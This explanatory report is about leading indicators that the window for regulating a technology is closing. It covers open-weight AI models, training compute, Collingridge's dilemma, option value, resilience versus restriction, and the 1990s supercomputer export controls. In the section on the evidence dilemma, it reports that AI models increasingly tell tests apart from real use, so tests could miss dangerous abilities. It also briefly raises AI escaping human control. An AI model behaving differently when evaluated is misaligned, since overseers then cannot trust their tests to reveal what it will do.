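# Leading indicators that the window for governing a technology is closing

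## What a governance window is and what would count as a warning

A governance window is the period in which a government can still carry out a particular policy towards a technology with trade-offs it would accept. Cheap copies, new suppliers or economic dependence can close the window, sometimes before the government has decided whether it wants the policy. Leading indicators are measurable quantities that change before the window closes. They are useful only if they change early enough for a law or treaty to take effect before then.

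The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, already plans around one such period. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the hacking skills of closed models, which stay on their developers' servers, with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. It put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. AISI treats those months as "preparation time", when people who defend computer networks can work with the strongest closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair the safeguards and withdraw the model, but AISI writes that "these options are lost permanently" once the model is public.

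### Weights, training and compute

An AI model of this kind consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that a program uses to turn an input into an output. During training, computers run the model on huge quantities of text or other data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. Compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

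Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train and only a few to run. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive.

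This difference largely determines where a government can intervene. Nobody can easily hide a building with 100,000 chips in it, and a small number of factories make nearly all high-end chips. Chip manufacturing is therefore a chokepoint, a stage of supply held by so few firms or states that whoever controls it controls the technology. Enriched uranium is the classic example. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that this physical bottleneck made nuclear non-proliferation at least somewhat enforceable, though at enormous cost. A file of model weights has no chokepoint of its own once it is public.

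### One technology, several windows

Each policy option has its own window, so one technology can have many. Suppose a government is worried about a new AI model. It might order a recall, stop exports, license the firms that develop such models, or forbid anyone to train a stronger successor. Recall and export controls on the model stop working first, on the day the developer publishes the weights. Export controls on chips may keep working for years, until foreign factories can supply equally good ones. Licensing works while only a handful of firms can afford the training, and it weakens gradually as more firms can. A ban on large training runs can be enforced for as long as such a run needs more chips than anyone can hide.

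In 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5, a closed model made by Anthropic, and Anthropic shut off access to it and to a second closed model, Mythos 5. These models could still be withdrawn, but as CyberScoop reported in *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*, older models and openly available Chinese ones could already do what had alarmed the government. By the time the government issued the order, it was too late to keep those abilities out of circulation.

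Whether a control can still work depends as much on its purpose as on its form. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. She argues that export controls on chips are useless against someone who wants to stack eight of them in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to limit how many players can build the enormous clusters needed for frontier training. The same regulation can therefore have stopped working long ago for one aim and still work well for another, so a claim that "the window has closed" means little unless it specifies the policy option and the aim.

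Closure is the point after which an option no longer works or becomes too burdensome. It can be technical, when the control fails even though officials enforce it, or political, when the control would work but the will or the power to impose it is gone. The early history of the atomic bomb is a political example. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, recounts how between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously discussed handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, an idea that would normally have looked naive. Support faded because of Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic manoeuvring. Fissile material was still a chokepoint, but governments were no longer ready to use that chokepoint jointly.

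A window that closes for political reasons may also reopen, but one that closes for technical reasons seldom does. Barnett classifies a state's refusal to accept international inspection as reversible, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. An indicator of technical closure deserves more weight than an equally reliable indicator of political closure, because a late response to it may have no effect.

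### Lead time, response time and false alarms

The vocabulary of indicators comes from the study of recessions. The Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook*, a 2001 guide to the main American indexes, sorts statistics by when they turn relative to the economy. Leading indicators, such as new orders and housing permits, tend to turn before the economy does. Coincident indicators, such as employment and production, turn with it, and lagging indicators, such as the average duration of unemployment, turn afterwards.

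Indicators that a policy option is being lost can be sorted the same way. Suppose a government controls exports of a machine. A foreign rival starting to build a factory is a leading indicator. The first sale of an equally good foreign machine is a coincident indicator, because it happens as the control stops working. The domestic maker's collapse in market share is a lagging indicator, which may be the best documented of the three but comes too late to save the control.

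Lead time is the interval between an indicator's warning and the closing of the window. Response time is how long a government needs to turn a warning into a rule in force. A warning is useful only if the lead time is longer than the response time, so the same signal may help a government that can act by decree in a month but be useless to one that needs three years to pass a statute. Both intervals can in principle be measured. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about AI in robots and other machines, proposes tracking how long information takes to reach the authorities ("reporting latency") separately from how long institutions take to react.

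Reporting delays can use up much of an indicator's lead time. The US leading index has turned down 8 to 20 months before recessions. Before 2001, the figure for each month came out about five weeks after the month ended. A forecaster who followed the traditional rule of thumb and waited for three consecutive monthly falls therefore saw the signal about four months after the decline began. Toner calls the interval between frontier models and widely available equivalents an "adaptation buffer" and says it can be lengthened by delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting the capability sooner.

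A false alarm occurs when the indicator moves but the option survives. The three-month rule produced false alarms in 1966, 1978, 1987 and 1995. Requiring a fourth month of decline removes two of them, but by The Conference Board's count the stricter rule matches only three of six recessions, and two of those matches came just as the recession began. Every threshold involves a similar trade-off between false alarms and missed events. In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart treat an indicator that crosses its threshold as a signal of a possible crisis within 24 months, and they set the thresholds to balance the risk of false signals against the risk of missed crises. Where closure is irreversible, a government has reason to accept more false alarms than a business forecaster would. It is hard to decide how many more, because a technology is easiest to control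 when the need for control is least clear, a difficulty known as Collingridge's dilemma.

Unlike a weather forecast, a warning that a governance window is closing can prevent the event it predicts. If officials respond by tightening a control and keep the window open, the warning will later look like a false alarm. Distinguishing it from a bad signal requires a history of what the authorities did.

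### Five families of signal

The candidate indicators fall into five families, and each could take away an option by a different route.

The simplest warning sign is free copies in circulation. A rule has to apply to someone, usually a maker or a seller, and there is no longer such a person once anyone can copy the design or program for free. Observers can measure how good the best free version is and how long it takes to match the controlled product.

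Falling cost closes the window more slowly. A licensing or inspection regime can handle ten buyers of an expensive machine, and perhaps a thousand, but it could hardly handle ten million once the machine is cheap. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough, and anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion. As a technology gets cheaper in this way, controls on it become more intrusive and less effective.

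Rising algorithmic efficiency also lowers cost, but it separately weakens rules based on an input such as training compute. A training threshold is an amount of compute above which legal duties or a ban apply. As efficiency improves, developers can train a model below the threshold that matches one that used to require far more compute than the threshold, with no change in the law. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even the low figure would cut it to a ninth in two years.

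Chokepoints disappear as more countries become suppliers. While only one country makes an essential part, its government can block access by refusing to sell. Once a second country makes one as good, refusing mostly sends buyers there, and the first government must either persuade the second to restrict sales too or drop its own restriction.

Entrenchment is the growth of investment, habits and interests around a technology, and it makes a control harder to impose politically more than it makes it harder to carry out. Firms that have borrowed against future sales will lobby against the control, and voters who use a product every day will resent losing it. Early technical choices also become harder to change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that design decisions and security protocols adopted now will shape what later governments can do, and that "policy windows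 do not remain open indefinitely". Entrenchment is probably the hardest of the five to put a date on, because a control can become too unpopular to impose while it would still work technically.

The families also affect one another. More efficient training increases what each untracked chip can do, and a falling price attracts new suppliers and new users with a stake in the technology. A single index might rise for several reasons at once, so it helps to know which mechanism each indicator is supposed to measure.

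### What past cases can test

Barnett doubts that the search will succeed. He concludes that for AI "there are no reliable indicators before a point of no return", so governments should act early. Older technologies allow at least a partial check, because their outcomes are known. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that the right model of governance depends largely on whether there are physical assets a government can monitor. His comparison concerns the choice of model, whereas studying when a window closes requires a closer look at individual controls. Four histories are suited to this: exports of supercomputers, exports of encryption, research on recombinant DNA (genetic material that scientists join together from different sources), and the spread of drones.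 Asking the same five questions about each makes them comparable.

1. What was the option, and what was it meant to achieve?
2. When did it stop working, and who judged that it had?
3. Which signals moved, and how long before?
4. What did the authorities do?
5. Did any signal mislead?

The second question includes "who" because people often disagree about when a window closed. An exporter gains from an early date and an enforcement agency from a late one, and moving the date two years later can turn a coincident indicator into a leading one.

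Four histories are a small sample, and hindsight affects which ones are chosen. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows how much such a choice can mislead. Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population under constant conditions, so that nothing was pushing it towards a threshold. In 266 runs it collapsed by chance. They then examined only those runs, much as a historian examines known disasters, and measured two standard warning signs, growing variance and growing autocorrelation (the resemblance of each value to the one before). Many of these runs showed strong upward trends in both measures compared with the full set of simulations. Anyone who studied only the collapses would have wrongly concluded that the signs had detected a population being pushed towards a threshold.

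The underlying error is to confuse two probabilities. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), a study of honey bee colonies, describes it as mistaking the chance of a signal before a known transition for the chance of a transition after a signal. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(closure | signal) = P(signal | closure) × P(closure) / P(signal)

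A signal that precedes most closures can still be wrong more often than it is right. Suppose that 20 of 100 policy options will close within five years. A signal appears before 18 of those closures, but also in 24 of the 80 cases where the option survives. Of the 42 cases in which an official would see the signal, only 18, or 43 per cent, end in closure. This percentage can't be calculated from histories of lost options, which include the 18 closures but leave out the 24 false alarms.

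Ecologists can estimate false-positive rates by monitoring systems that do not collapse. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review of the field, calls such monitoring essential, and the bee study tested whether the signals distinguished colonies that died from colonies that survived. Economists can also test a warning system on crises that occurred after it was designed. Edison, in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, extended the method of Kaminsky and colleagues and found that it anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well, though with several weaknesses. Technology policy researchers have no comparable set of repeated events. They can look within each history for false alarms and for options that remained open after people predicted they would close, but four cases are too few to estimate a false-positive rate.

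Historical cases can still show how a control failed and in what order things happened. Hatz finds that much of the value scholars draw from nuclear history does not depend on AI resembling nuclear weapons, because the comparison gives them concepts for describing strategy and examples of policies that failed. She also considers it useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI, and why.

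## Why control gets harder with time, and whether to act before the evidence is in

A closing window matters more when governments don't know early enough what they want to do with it. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that this is usually the case. By the time governments know enough to justify a control, they can often no longer impose it easily.

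### Collingridge's dilemma

A new technology is easy to change, because few people own it and no other industry relies on it, but nobody can yet say with confidence what harm it will do. Parson explains in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that an early technology is still changing. Its effects depend on what firms build from it, how widely they sell it and how people change their behaviour around it, so observers learn about the harm mainly from wide use. But wide use also entrenches the technology, and other technologies come to depend on it. By then, in Collingridge's words, which Genus and Stirling (2018) quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, "control has become costly and slow".

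Controlling a technology can be slow and expensive but still possible. Parson points out that decades of fairly successful environmental and safety regulation show that societies can sometimes control their technologies. He treats the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control that is severe for some risks and mild for others.

He also describes pressures that would delay control at any stage. The benefits of an innovation are usually immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to come later and fall on everyone. He cites work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries and similar resources, where nobody knows exactly how large a catch is sustainable and political pressure pushes officials towards the more optimistic estimates. A government can therefore have reasonable evidence and still miss its window because it interprets that evidence too optimistically.

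A related difficulty is the pacing problem, which is that law changes more slowly than technology. Larry Downes wrote in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while society, the economy and the law change in small steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, notes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, whereas major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. A faster legislature would solve the pacing problem but not Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators still would not know, early on, which law to pass.

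### Testing the assumptions about time, knowledge and power

Liebert and Schmidt (2010) find in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that the dilemma rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and power. They doubt all three assumptions, which can be checked against the record of past regulation.

The claim that control gets harder with time assumes that a technology moves in one direction, from research through development to the market. Liebert and Schmidt object that innovation is full of feedback loops, and that Collingridge is vague about what counts as "early" and "late". Cars show that late control can work, since governments cleaned up exhausts even though they started after millions of dirty cars were on the roads. Parson sees the same pattern in many of the environmental successes of the past forty years. As an activity grows, its harm becomes harder to dismiss, and engineers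 show that cleaner designs work at moderate cost. Advocates of regulation often fail once or twice before they succeed.

So control can become politically easier with time. But Parson adds the condition that the environment must be able to withstand the damage until regulation arrives. The pattern is therefore not reassuring where damage is sudden or irreversible. Published model weights also never wear out, unlike dirty cars, which their owners eventually replace with cleaner ones.

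People can often foresee a technology's harm without foreseeing how the technology will develop, contrary to the assumption about knowledge. If an unfamiliar industrial process burns fuel or leaks solvent, chemists already know a good deal about what the fumes or solvent will do. Most of the successes Parson describes are of this kind. The assumption holds much better when the route to harm is itself new. Chlorofluorocarbons were already in large-scale use when Molina and Rowland worked out in the 1970s that these chemicals could destroy stratospheric ozone. Parson concludes that a newly identified mechanism of harm predicts difficulty and delay better than a new technology does.

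Parson expects trouble in two other situations. In the first, the harm depends mostly on how people respond, as with the effect of smartphones on driving or on adolescents. In the second, which he thinks includes AI, a single name covers many different activities, so a law written for that name covers too much or too little. Liebert and Schmidt offer a partial remedy for poor foresight. Even when nobody can predict the consequences of research, outsiders can examine what its sponsors intend it for.

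Finally, Collingridge sees control mainly as something politicians impose on a technology from outside. Liebert and Schmidt reply that researchers and many others also steer it from inside. Some of Parson's cases support them. When scientists proposed experiments that might make lethal influenza viruses transmissible between people, experts disagreed about whether the danger was serious. But much of the work depended on public money, and the US government could suspend funding while it assessed the risk.

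Control can also remain strong long after a technology is in use. Civil aviation and nuclear power are decades old and still strictly regulated. Parson attributes this to a limited number of facilities or standard designs, technically competent operators, and a fear of disaster so widespread that hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle. He admits that a few decades may be too short to judge a risk of rare catastrophes. He contrasts these technologies with gene-editing kits, which hobbyists could buy for about $200 when he wrote. Once thousands of people can work at home, he sees only two broad choices: intervene earlier, in research and innovation, or "give up, ride the wave, and assume it will all be fine". The number of people who hold a capability may therefore be a more useful indicator for regulators than the technology's age.

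### Choosing technologies that stay easy to correct

Writers who cite the dilemma often leave out Collingridge's answer to it. He thought people would always make mistakes about technology, so they should prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. He used "control cost" to mean the cost of remedying a decision that turns out to be wrong. When nobody can estimate this cost in advance, he favoured options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less money. He also advised keeping several technical options open, so that society does not depend on any one of them.

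Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge thought made a technology inflexible. From case studies of system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, he drew four warning signs: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He also described a "hedging circle", in which planners build extra supply in case demand grows, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the resulting demand seems to prove the planners right. Competition can narrow the choices further when every rival is trying to perfect the same design. Dogmatism can also narrow them when the experts who judge a technology work for the organisations committed to it.

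Collingridge used these features to compare technologies. They could also serve as leading indicators of entrenchment if measured every year for a single technology. The right-hand column below lists possible measures.

| Feature | Why it makes correction harder | Possible signal |
|---|---|---|
| Long lead time | Mistakes appear only after years of commitment | Average time from approval to operation; capacity ordered but unfinished |
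| Large units | Each reversal is expensive, and there are few chances to learn | Size of the largest new unit; share of output from the biggest few |
| High capital cost | Owners lose their investment if policy changes | Fixed costs as a share of total costs; debt secured on future sales |
| Specialised infrastructure | Owners cannot easily put it to another use | Share of sites and equipment with no alternative use |
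| Hedging circle | New supply creates the demand that planners forecast | Price cuts or promotions needed to fill new capacity |
| Competition over one design | Alternatives lose funding and skilled people | Share of research spending on rival approaches |
| Dogmatism | Critics lack money or access to information | Share of safety research with independent funding |

The first four signals would miss an important case, the open-weight model, which looks very flexible by these measures even though its developer cannot recall it. Collingridge studied mostly large physical systems, where scale was the obstacle to correction. For anything people can copy, a government also needs to know whether anyone can still correct or recall the copies.

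The same indicator can also mean that one policy is getting harder and another easier. A vast data centre is expensive and specialised, so its owners will fight any attempt to close it, but inspectors can easily find it. As data centres grow, it therefore becomes harder for a government to reverse course and easier for it to license the largest operators.

Collingridge's advice has critics. Liebert and Schmidt suggest that anyone who applied his criteria strictly might develop no new technologies. Genus and Stirling observe that his preference for small, reversible steps is hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change, which require fast, broad transformation. Nordmann, in *A forensics of wishing*, objects to treating the dilemma as a puzzle with a solution, because that makes the future an object of technical design. His objection limits what indicators can do, since they may show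 that an option is disappearing but not whether people will later wish they had used it.

### What an open option is worth

Keeping options open has a downside. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out when it is still worthwhile. They considered irreversible decisions, such as developing a wilderness, and showed that the chance to wait and learn has a value of its own, called option value, even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk. A calculation that only compares acting now with never acting omits this value.

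Suppose a government must decide whether to permit a technology that it could not recall once released. Releasing it now would bring benefits worth 10 in the first period. In the second period, the technology would bring benefits worth 50 if it is harmless and damage worth 100 if it is dangerous. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is dangerous, and testing during the first period will show whether it is.

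Release now: 10 + (0.8 × 50) − (0.2 × 100) = 30

Wait, then release only if harmless: 0.8 × 50 = 40

Waiting is better than releasing now, even though releasing now has an expected value well above zero. By waiting, the government gives up 10 in early benefits but avoids an expected loss of 20, so it comes out ahead if it spends less than 10 on enforcing the delay.

Now suppose the chance of danger is only 5 per cent.

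Release now: 10 + (0.95 × 50) − (0.05 × 100) = 52.5

Wait, then release only if harmless: 0.95 × 50 = 47.5

The option is now worth 5 and still costs 10, so the government should not wait. With these payoffs, the break-even point is a 10 per cent chance of danger.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the tests reveal something and the delay holds. If the tests reveal nothing, the government faces the same gamble one period later, when it is worth only 20, and has lost the early benefits. The delay may also fail. In the 20 per cent case, suppose somebody abroad may release an equivalent technology in the meantime. If that happens, the public gets the gamble worth 20 whatever the tests show, so waiting is the better choice only if the chance of such a release is below one half. Leading indicators of technical closure help officials estimate that chance.

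Irreversibility is a reason for caution about rules as well as technologies. A temporary ban might become permanent through habit or lobbying, and people could then lose a harmless technology for good. In the same example, with no risk of a leak, waiting is better only if the chance of a permanent ban is below one quarter.

Collingridge would have disliked these calculations because, as Genus and Stirling explain, he thought that assigning probabilities to things nobody understands hides ignorance instead of dealing with it. No government knows whether the risk from a new technology is 20 per cent or 5 per cent. The example is therefore more useful for showing which facts would change the decision than for deciding what to do.

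### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues write that governments face an "evidence dilemma" over AI. Acting too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Collingridge worried chiefly that the technology would become entrenched, and the evidence dilemma adds the risk of entrenching bad policy.

Evidence about AI arrives slowly, partly because tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. Developers also know much that governments do not, such as what data they trained on and what problems they found internally, and have commercial reasons to keep some of it private.

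A government can try to shorten the wait for evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify, study and debate the risks. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have called for or begun to introduce such measures, including safety evaluations, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. These measures are easier to reverse than a ban, and they make a government more likely to learn something while it waits. But they do little to stop the technology from spreading in the meantime. Barnett advises acting early partly because of that danger.

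Demands for more evidence can also be a delaying tactic. Casper and colleagues point to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which calls for "evidence-based" policy served to play down the need for action. People who ask for evidence about AI aren't necessarily stalling, but these precedents suggest that a government should say in advance what evidence would be enough, since otherwise the standard can keep rising.

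Parson wants regulators to act under deeper uncertainty than they usually accept, using controls that they can later tighten, loosen or redirect. He wants the risk assessments behind those controls to take disciplined speculation seriously, including speculation about how people might want to use a new capability. He acknowledges that changing rules quickly requires delegating more authority to technical experts, which raises questions about democratic legitimacy and about how a regulated firm could appeal.

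### The case against pre-emptive control

Opponents of early regulation, many of them American libertarians, emphasise harms that are hard to see. When a regulator wrongly blocks a useful product, the people it would have helped may never know, whereas the victims of a harmful product that was wrongly permitted can complain. A strict precautionary principle makes wrongful blocking more likely because it requires developers to prove that an innovation is harmless before they can introduce it, which no one could do for a tool with thousands of possible uses.

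Critics of early control also complain that its advocates rarely provide a detailed plan. Calling for a new agency is much easier than specifying which uses it would restrict before any harm has occurred. Societies have usually coped by adapting their habits and institutions as problems appeared. On this view, the pacing problem is partly a benefit, because slow law leaves room for experiment. Where some guidance is necessary, voluntary standards and codes of conduct can change faster than statutes.

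There is some historical support for waiting for evidence. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) recalls that when steam trains were new, authorities worried that passengers would die from lack of oxygen at more than 20 miles an hour, and neglected the much greater danger of exploding pressure vessels. The essay still rejects waiting, which it compares to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. It argues that "not acting is not just a pause but a decision" because inaction also shapes society. That is true, but it doesn't establish whether acting or waiting is better. The comparison with pollution is strongest where the damage would be hard to clean up later.

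A legal commitment not to regulate also limits lawmakers' later options. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, welcomes the result because AI might require urgent action at any point, and a moratorium would have restricted how lawmakers could respond. But he thinks the debate neglected the fair question of when it is too early to regulate a fast-moving technology.

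### Resilience or restriction

Some critics of restriction want governments to do more outside the technology itself. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse of AI should lie outside the models. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's. Email filters, browser protections and staff training can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

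In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. They expect it to escalate. If the best freely available models are only months behind the frontier, governments would have to go beyond controlling a few companies and also restrict open-weight models, and perhaps even paid access to capable closed ones. Each new technology with both good and bad uses could then justify a further extension of state power. They also argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if nobody had invested in other defences.

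Their main precedent is computer security. Automated tools that find software flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years. Defenders had better access to their own systems than attackers did, and used the tools to fix the flaws. For biological attacks, the two authors recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Both measures would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

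*AI as Normal Technology* concedes that the transition to AI probably won't be smooth, just as the early internet went through a period when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. The paper also acknowledges that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which the US federal government does badly. There is a deeper conflict as well. Making powerful AI widely available would help society resist concentrated power, but it would be dangerous if AI systems could escape human control.

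*AI Is Not Normal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that AI resembles earlier technologies. It argues that gradual effects do not show that a technology is normal, because the effects may be gradual only at first. It accepts that their policy conclusions may still be right, since slowing down defenders while their adversaries advance would be especially dangerous with an abnormal technology. A review in Jotwell makes the narrower point that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

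The evidence for resilience is also thin. Bengio and colleagues find that efforts to build it for AI are uneven and largely untested, and that nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more. They report that industry-linked initiatives have pledged tens of millions of dollars, which is little for protecting hospitals, power grids and public health. Computer security has an encouraging record, but a software company can send out a fix overnight, and no equally fast fix exists for a population exposed to a new pathogen.

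The two strategies conflict less when restriction is temporary. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could help by giving defenders time to prepare, and Toner's "adaptation buffer" rests on the same idea. How much the time helps depends on how quickly defenders can use it. A software firm may repair its most serious flaws in four months, but a hospital that needs two years to replace its computers will still be exposed after that.

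## Supercomputer export controls in the 1990s: a regime that measured its own limits

In 1995, the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a Stanford University study of whether American controls on supercomputer exports could still work. In the resulting report, *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) devised a test that officials could repeat every year. It compared the most powerful computer that the government could no longer keep from an adversary with the least powerful one that could do important military work. The controls were useful only while that work required a more powerful computer than an adversary could get despite them.

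### What the control was for

Until the mid-1980s, an American firm needed the government's permission to sell almost any computer to a communist country. That became impractical once factories around the world were making millions of personal computers, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped controlling the simplest models. Controls on high-performance machines remained. The United States had agreed in 1984 to coordinate its rules for these machines with Japan, whose firms had begun to compete at the top of the market.

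The controls were meant to hinder potential adversaries in designing nuclear weapons, breaking codes and hunting submarines. For most destinations, a firm needed a licence to export any machine above a performance threshold, and the licence could require safeguards such as round-the-clock surveillance of the computer. From 1991 the threshold was set in Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated a machine's Mtops from its hardware alone, without running a program on it. When the Stanford study began, the threshold was 1,500 Mtops.

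### Three premises

Goodman and colleagues argued that such a policy makes sense only if three things are true:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security are impossible to solve, or possible to solve only badly, without high-performance computers.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems.
3. High-performance computers have features that make effective control possible.

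Controlling supercomputer exports makes sense only if some problems important to national security require a supercomputer, some countries of concern are able to use one for those problems, and officials have a practical way to control the machines. If either of the first two premises is false, there is no reason for a control. For example, a supercomputer that can help design an advanced fighter aircraft is of little use to a country that can't build one. If the third is false, the policy fails even if it is desirable. Goodman and colleagues thought all three premises had held during the Cold War, when there were few known cases of an adversary secretly acquiring and using a Western supercomputer.

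Expressing the premises in Mtops made them testable. The threshold had to be above the performance that officials could no longer control, or it would be unenforceable, and below the performance that important military uses needed, or it would allow exports of the machines that mattered. If no number met both conditions, the control could no longer work. The researchers left it mainly to foreign policy and intelligence officials to judge which countries could make good use of the machines.

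### The lower bound

The lower bound is the performance of the most powerful computer that officials can no longer control. Goodman and colleagues admitted that where it lies is partly a matter of opinion, because control gets harder gradually and people disagree about how much effort is tolerable. They based their judgement on several observable features.

A machine that needs liquid cooling and its own room is harder to move unnoticed than a cabinet that runs in an ordinary office. A manufacturer can keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands, and companies' estimates of where tracking becomes difficult ranged from about 200 units to several thousand. A firm that installs every machine itself knows where each one goes, but it may lose track of those it sells in bulk to dealers. Price affects all of this because it determines the number of buyers. Half a million dollars was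 an important limit because many university and company departments could spend that much on their own authority.

Scalable computers, to which owners could easily add processors, offered a more direct way round the rule. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold one such model for $128,000 with 2 processors and $1.2 million with 18. A buyer could import a small version, below the threshold, and add processors later without the manufacturer's knowledge. Silicon Graphics and its competitor Cray were confident that they knew where nearly all their machines were, but they could no longer be sure how powerful each one had become.

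The last feature was age. Owners replace computers after a few years, and the old ones enter a second-hand market where the manufacturer may lose track of them. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a model of this kind becomes uncontrollable about two years after it goes on sale. This assumption made the lower bound a leading indicator. Machines that would be uncontrollable in 1997 were coming onto the market in 1995, so the researchers could estimate the bound two years ahead largely from existing products, but had to extrapolate beyond that.

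They also examined what Russia, China and India could build for themselves, because a control achieves little if the buyer has an equally good machine at home. India's weather bureau received a Cray in 1986 under safeguards that barred the country's other scientists from using it. Such conditions and high prices frustrated Indian institutes, so they built their own computers from commercially available chips and exported a few. But by 1995 American machines from the ordinary workstation market had overtaken most, if not all, of what the three countries produced. The lower bound therefore depended mainly on American products.

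Goodman and colleagues estimated that in mid-1995 export controls could not be enforced on computers below 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second). They expected this limit to reach about 7,500 Mtops by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The export control threshold of 1,500 Mtops was therefore already far too low to enforce.

### The upper bound

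To find the upper bound, the researchers asked scientists and engineers for the least computing power on which their programs would still be useful. People who work with supercomputers usually want more power, and existing records mostly showed the power they had or hoped to get. The researchers reviewed data on about 700 Defense Department applications, but the study took only about three months, so they could interview people about only a small fraction.

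The computing power needed for weather forecasting depended heavily on the task. A workstation of about 200 Mtops could run a global model with a resolution of 120 kilometres. A typical 45-kilometre model for planning military operations needed more than 10,000 Mtops. The researchers saw no feasible countermeasure to an enemy with better forecasts, except to change one's own plans.

Some of the original reasons for the control no longer applied. A country could design a first-generation nuclear weapon on computers that anyone could buy, and networks of ordinary workstations could do significant code-breaking. But the study found two groups of military uses above the lower bound. One began at about 7,000 Mtops and included radar imaging and the development of acoustic sensors. The other began at about 10,000 Mtops and included military weather forecasting and the simulation of nuclear explosions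 by countries with data from past tests.

In mid-1995 the window was therefore the gap between the lower bound, at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops, and the first important group of uses, at 7,000 Mtops. Officials could enforce a threshold anywhere in that gap and lose control over very few uses beyond those they already could not control.

The upper bound could move too. Better algorithms reduce the computing power a task needs, while faster computers make new tasks possible. The researchers also had figures only for American practice, and they acknowledged that scientists with poor hardware sometimes manage with less. Some uses may therefore have escaped control sooner than the hardware trend implied.

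### When each group of uses would escape

Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to pass 7,000 Mtops in 1997 and gave no date for 10,000. The dates below are calculated from their figures and do not appear in the study. The calculation treats their estimates for 1996 (4,800 Mtops) and 1997 (7,600) as mid-year values, places 16,000 at the end of 1999, and assumes steady percentage growth between these points.

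Growth from 1996 to 1997: 7,600 / 4,800 = 1.58 times a year

Time from 4,800 to 7,000: ln(7,000 / 4,800) / ln(1.58) = 0.82 years, which gives spring 1997

Growth from 1997 to 1999: (16,000 / 7,600)^(1/2.5) = 1.35 times a year

Time from 7,600 to 10,000: ln(10,000 / 7,600) / ln(1.35) = 0.91 years, which gives mid-1998

When the study came out in November 1995, the government therefore had about a year and a half left to control the 7,000 group and about two and a half years left to control the 10,000 group. The second estimate may be too long, because the study expected the bound to pass 16,000 before the decade ended.

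Both dates depend on the assumption that control lasts for two years after a model goes on sale. Workstation makers often made 70 to 90 per cent of a model's lifetime sales in those two years, so control might fail after only one. In that case, the researchers thought thresholds between 5,000 and 7,000 Mtops would become increasingly obsolete during 1996.

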